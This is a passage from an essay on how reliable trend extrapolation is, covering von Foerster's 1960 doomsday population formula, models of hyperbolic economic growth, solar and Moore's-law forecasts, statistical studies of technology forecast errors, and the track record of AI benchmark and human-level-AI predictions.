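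AI forecasts fall somewhere between World3 and climate models in the quality of their data. American Scientist contrasts World3 with climate models, whose researchers have collected measurements for decades, quantify their errors and work mainly with well-understood physics. METR and Epoch AI also publish measurements with margins of error, which World3 lacked. But they have only a few years of data, and no established law connects a benchmark score to the pace of research. Publishing a social forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If governments had rationed metals in response to The Limits to Growth, or if they slowed AI development in response to METR's chart, a failed forecast would not show that its model was wrong.

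AI forecasts have the advantage that they can be tested soon, and forecasters need early tests to learn from their mistakes. Ge and colleagues' curve implied a ceiling on time horizons that newer systems passed in the month the paper appeared, whereas the central claim of *The Limits to Growth* is still unresolved more than fifty years after publication. Even a 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026 gave a date by which it could be checked.

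## Other long-range extrapolations that can now be checked

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published that population forecast in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026). Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) takes the choice of date as a joke.

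The equation had a real argument behind it, though. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as they crowd each other. People can cooperate and share what they learn, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population would grow by a higher percentage each year. In their fit the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population, which gives

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

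where N is the population and t is the date in years. Each time the years remaining halve, the population roughly doubles. The table compares the formula with the real figures, which up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
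|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | infinite before 2030 | |

The formula's estimate of world population was about 8% too low in 1960 and stayed too low for three decades. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday date. By 2020 the formula's estimate was 3.4 times the actual population.

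The growth rate departed from the formula long before the population fell behind it. The formula requires growth to speed up every decade, but real growth slowed in the 1970s and was well below the formula's rate in the 1980s. The population stayed ahead until the 1990s only because it had already built up a lead. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in growth to the early 1960s, and says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Roodman dates the peak, 2.1% a year, to 1968.

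For most of history, a society that produced more could feed more people, who in turn produced more. Davidson explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the demographic transition, the move to smaller families as countries develop, stopped higher output from leading to more workers. The transition began in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century and reached most of the others after 1960. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that halving the rate would hold the population steady, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

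Their stated margin of error could not account for such a change. They gave the date to within about five years, and claimed that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300, but all these margins assume that the equation is right and will stay right. The same equation, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and his colleagues noted that the equation loses its meaning that far back, but it can also fail for future dates.

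### Accelerating growth in economic history

Kremer gave the population curve an economic explanation. Suppose that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × population,

where g is research productivity per person. Suppose also that population rises until people are back at subsistence, so that better technology leads to more people and not to higher incomes. If land accounts for a third of output, population grows three times as fast as technology, and its growth rate is again proportional to its size.

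In Kremer's data, population growth rises from about 0.0003% a year a million years ago to 2% in the 1960s. Growth can accelerate this way even if ideas become harder to find. If each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population. Kremer also reports that among societies isolated from each other, those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in population and technology. This supports his mechanism better than the curve does, because many equations would fit a rising curve. To account for the recent slowdown, he also assumes that people have fewer children once incomes are high enough. The slowdown was already over twenty years old by 1993, so he did not predict it.

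Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, doubted that economic output followed a single accelerating curve. He fitted three exponentials, with output doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The three exponentials fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only three.

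Hanson then extrapolated the jumps between the exponentials. Each new way of growing had been more than a hundred times as fast as the last, so the next one, perhaps arriving within a century, might double output every two weeks or so. That forecast rests on two or three past jumps and can't be tested yet, but part of his model can. In his preferred fit, the industrial economy was still gradually taking over, and world output should have doubled in about 13 years during the early twenty-first century. According to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

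Roodman returned to the single curve and added randomness. In his model, the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a power B, with random shocks that carry forward into later growth. He estimated B at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Any value above zero makes growth hyperbolic, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is one in 10^69, a figure Roodman does not believe. He interprets the infinity as a sign of instability, and shows that adding natural resources that the economy depletes can turn the explosion into a collapse.

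The forecast for 2047 can be checked long before then. Leaving out the random shocks, growth in a given year is 1/(B × years remaining), which for 2020 comes to

1/(0.55 × 27) ≈ 6.7%.

World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Under the formula, growth would reach almost 11% by 2030. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than his model expected, and that growth in the nineteenth century had been faster. The page *Hyperbolic growth* quotes the observation that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to about 3.5%. With B at 0.55, three doublings should have tripled the rate.

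In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questions whether long-run growth followed a curve that could be extrapolated. He concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains this at least as well as a hyperbola does. Most of the older data are extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

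A modest error in one figure of Kremer's population table would undo the pattern. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of this criticism in the discussion below the essay, but thought the case for continuous acceleration was about as strong as before. He argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data, and that a series of separate exponentials needs more parameters to fit the same history. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, even though any positive B leads to a singularity. He also agreed that acceleration may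 come in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Garfinkel seems right that the ancient data cannot support strong conclusions. The remaining argument rests on the feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and more ideas support more people. The demographic transition broke that loop, but AI systems that could replace human researchers might restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. Economic history therefore suggests how an AI explosion could happen, but whether it would happen depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks, which can't be inferred from Bronze Age population figures.

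### Forecasts that growth would flatten

The opposite mistake is to assume that fast growth will soon slow. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016 and reached 1,000 gigawatts in 2022. The projection implied growth of 12% a year, while actual growth up to 2016 was about 40%. For years after 2009, the IEA's reports kept projecting that yearly installations would stay roughly flat, although installations had been rising steeply.

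In the IEA's defence, it does not call its main scenarios forecasts. They describe what would follow from governments' existing policies, so they deliberately left out the new policies that governments kept adopting. But the scenarios also underestimated a feedback loop: as manufacturers make more solar panels, they learn to make them more cheaply, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. A forecaster who extended the growth rate would have been much more accurate, even without understanding the policies or the feedback loop.

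Moore's law began as an extrapolation from about six years of data. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components manufacturers could economically put on a chip had doubled every year, to roughly 60. He projected 65,000 by 1975, which turned out to be about right for the most advanced chips. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

People have been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades. In 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, warned in Science that transistors were approaching limits for which there were no known solutions. He was right about the problems, but within about a dozen years manufacturers had introduced new insulating materials and transistors that rise above the chip's surface. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, meaning that buyers could no longer expect performance at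 a given price to double every year and a half.

The rapid growth in processor clock speeds did stop. Intel's desktop processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a factor of 38. After that, shrinking transistors no longer reduced their power use proportionally, so faster chips became too hot. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide up. The cost per transistor also fell more slowly from the 2010s.

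Transistor counts kept rising, helped somewhat by packaging chips together. Thorstad's figure of 114 billion for 2022 matches Apple's M1 Ultra, which joins two chips of 57 billion transistors each. Counting only one of them reduces the record from 25 doublings to 24. Someone who predicted in 2004 that "chips" would stop improving was right about clock speed but badly wrong about transistor counts. AI depends mostly on transistor counts, because thousands of processors can share the work of training a neural network.

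### How well past trends predict technology

Individual cases cannot show how often extrapolation works. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested it on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. For each past year, they fitted several formulas using only the data available up to then, and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

The best formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If production had stopped, Wright's law would have predicted that costs would stop falling, while Moore's law would have predicted that they would keep falling at the same rate. Whether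 AI progress depends on growth in compute or just on the passage of time can't be settled from past data either, because compute has also grown exponentially.

In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used a similar method on 53 technologies to work out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. In the simplest version, a forecast n years ahead that uses m years of data has a typical error of

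K × √(n + n²/m),

where K is the size of the random change in a normal year. The n under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The n²/m comes from having misjudged the trend itself, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. Suppose K is 15%. About two thirds of outcomes should then be within the following factors of the forecast.

| Years ahead | With 20 years of data | With 5 years of data |
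|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next, which widens the forecast range. With that correction, the forecast errors in the historical data agreed well with the formula. Five years of data are almost as good as twenty for forecasting one year ahead but far worse for forecasting twenty years ahead, and many AI trends have a history of five years or less.

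These results probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because trends attract attention when they last. Suppose a hundred technologies start to improve quickly and each has a 10% chance per year of stalling. After twenty years, about twelve are still on trend. Someone who studies only those twelve may conclude that such trends are very stable, but each still has a 10% chance of stalling in the next year. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs had shown no clear improvement, which is reasonable for a study of improving technologies but removes many of the trends that stalled early. Cost and output statistics are also more likely to exist for products that succeeded.

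Even among the survivors, the shape of the trend is open to dispute. In the same discussion of Garfinkel's essay, one commenter cited both studies as evidence that exponential improvement often lasts for decades, while another thought many of the curves seemed to level off, but neither had run a statistical test.

Examples of failed forecasts are subject to selection bias too. People remember von Foerster's doomsday forecast and *The Limits to Growth* because they were dramatic, but few people write about a correct ten-year forecast of the price of a plastic.

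### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions of the best scores in June 2022. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 7% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 13%, and it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and Chinchilla reached 67.5%. But progress was slower than they predicted on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

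The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, who are forecasters with very good records on political and economic questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious, since events with a probability of 8.6% do occur, but they also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

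Forecasts of human-level AI have been too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that many placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. They also found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts.

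The two records are compatible because they concern different kinds of forecast. Benchmark forecasters had a defined test and a recent score to work from, and those who were wrong had mostly expected slower progress. Simon had no measured trend that led to human-level AI, only a few impressive programs and a belief that the remaining problems were similar. Modern forecasters have far better measurements, but to get from a test score to all human work they still have to make the same assumption. It would be a mistake to move every forecast of transformative AI earlier because benchmark progress was underestimated, or to dismiss a benchmark forecast because Simon was wrong about human-level AI.

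### From one year to a change of regime

For the coming year, extending the current trend is hard to beat as a forecast, as long as the test still has room for higher scores. The technology studies support this, as do the benchmark forecasts, in which people who expected a slowdown usually did worse. An error in the estimated growth rate also has little time to compound. Time horizons would rise eightfold in a year if they doubled every four months, and 3.3-fold if they doubled every seven. These forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, which is within the measurement error for some of METR's estimates.

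Over five years, the gap between the two forecasts widens to a factor of 86. A forecaster can reasonably expect large improvements over that period, because most of the trends in these studies continued for at least that long. But nobody knows the growth rate well enough to predict a precise level for 2031 or a precise date, a problem that AI 2027's critics found even in a forecast of less than three years. The forecast range should be wider still if growth depends on an input, such as investment, that may not keep pace.

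A trend can fit the data well for a long time and still break without warning from the fit itself. World population followed von Foerster's curve, with errors of about 7%, through plagues, wars and the Industrial Revolution, then left it when families in most of the world became smaller. Demographers could have looked for that change in birth rates, which respond decades before population size does. Similarly, in AI, slower growth in compute or a higher cost per improvement would point to a slowdown, and a rise in the share of research that AI systems complete without help would point to an acceleration, possibly well before either appears in the best benchmark scores.
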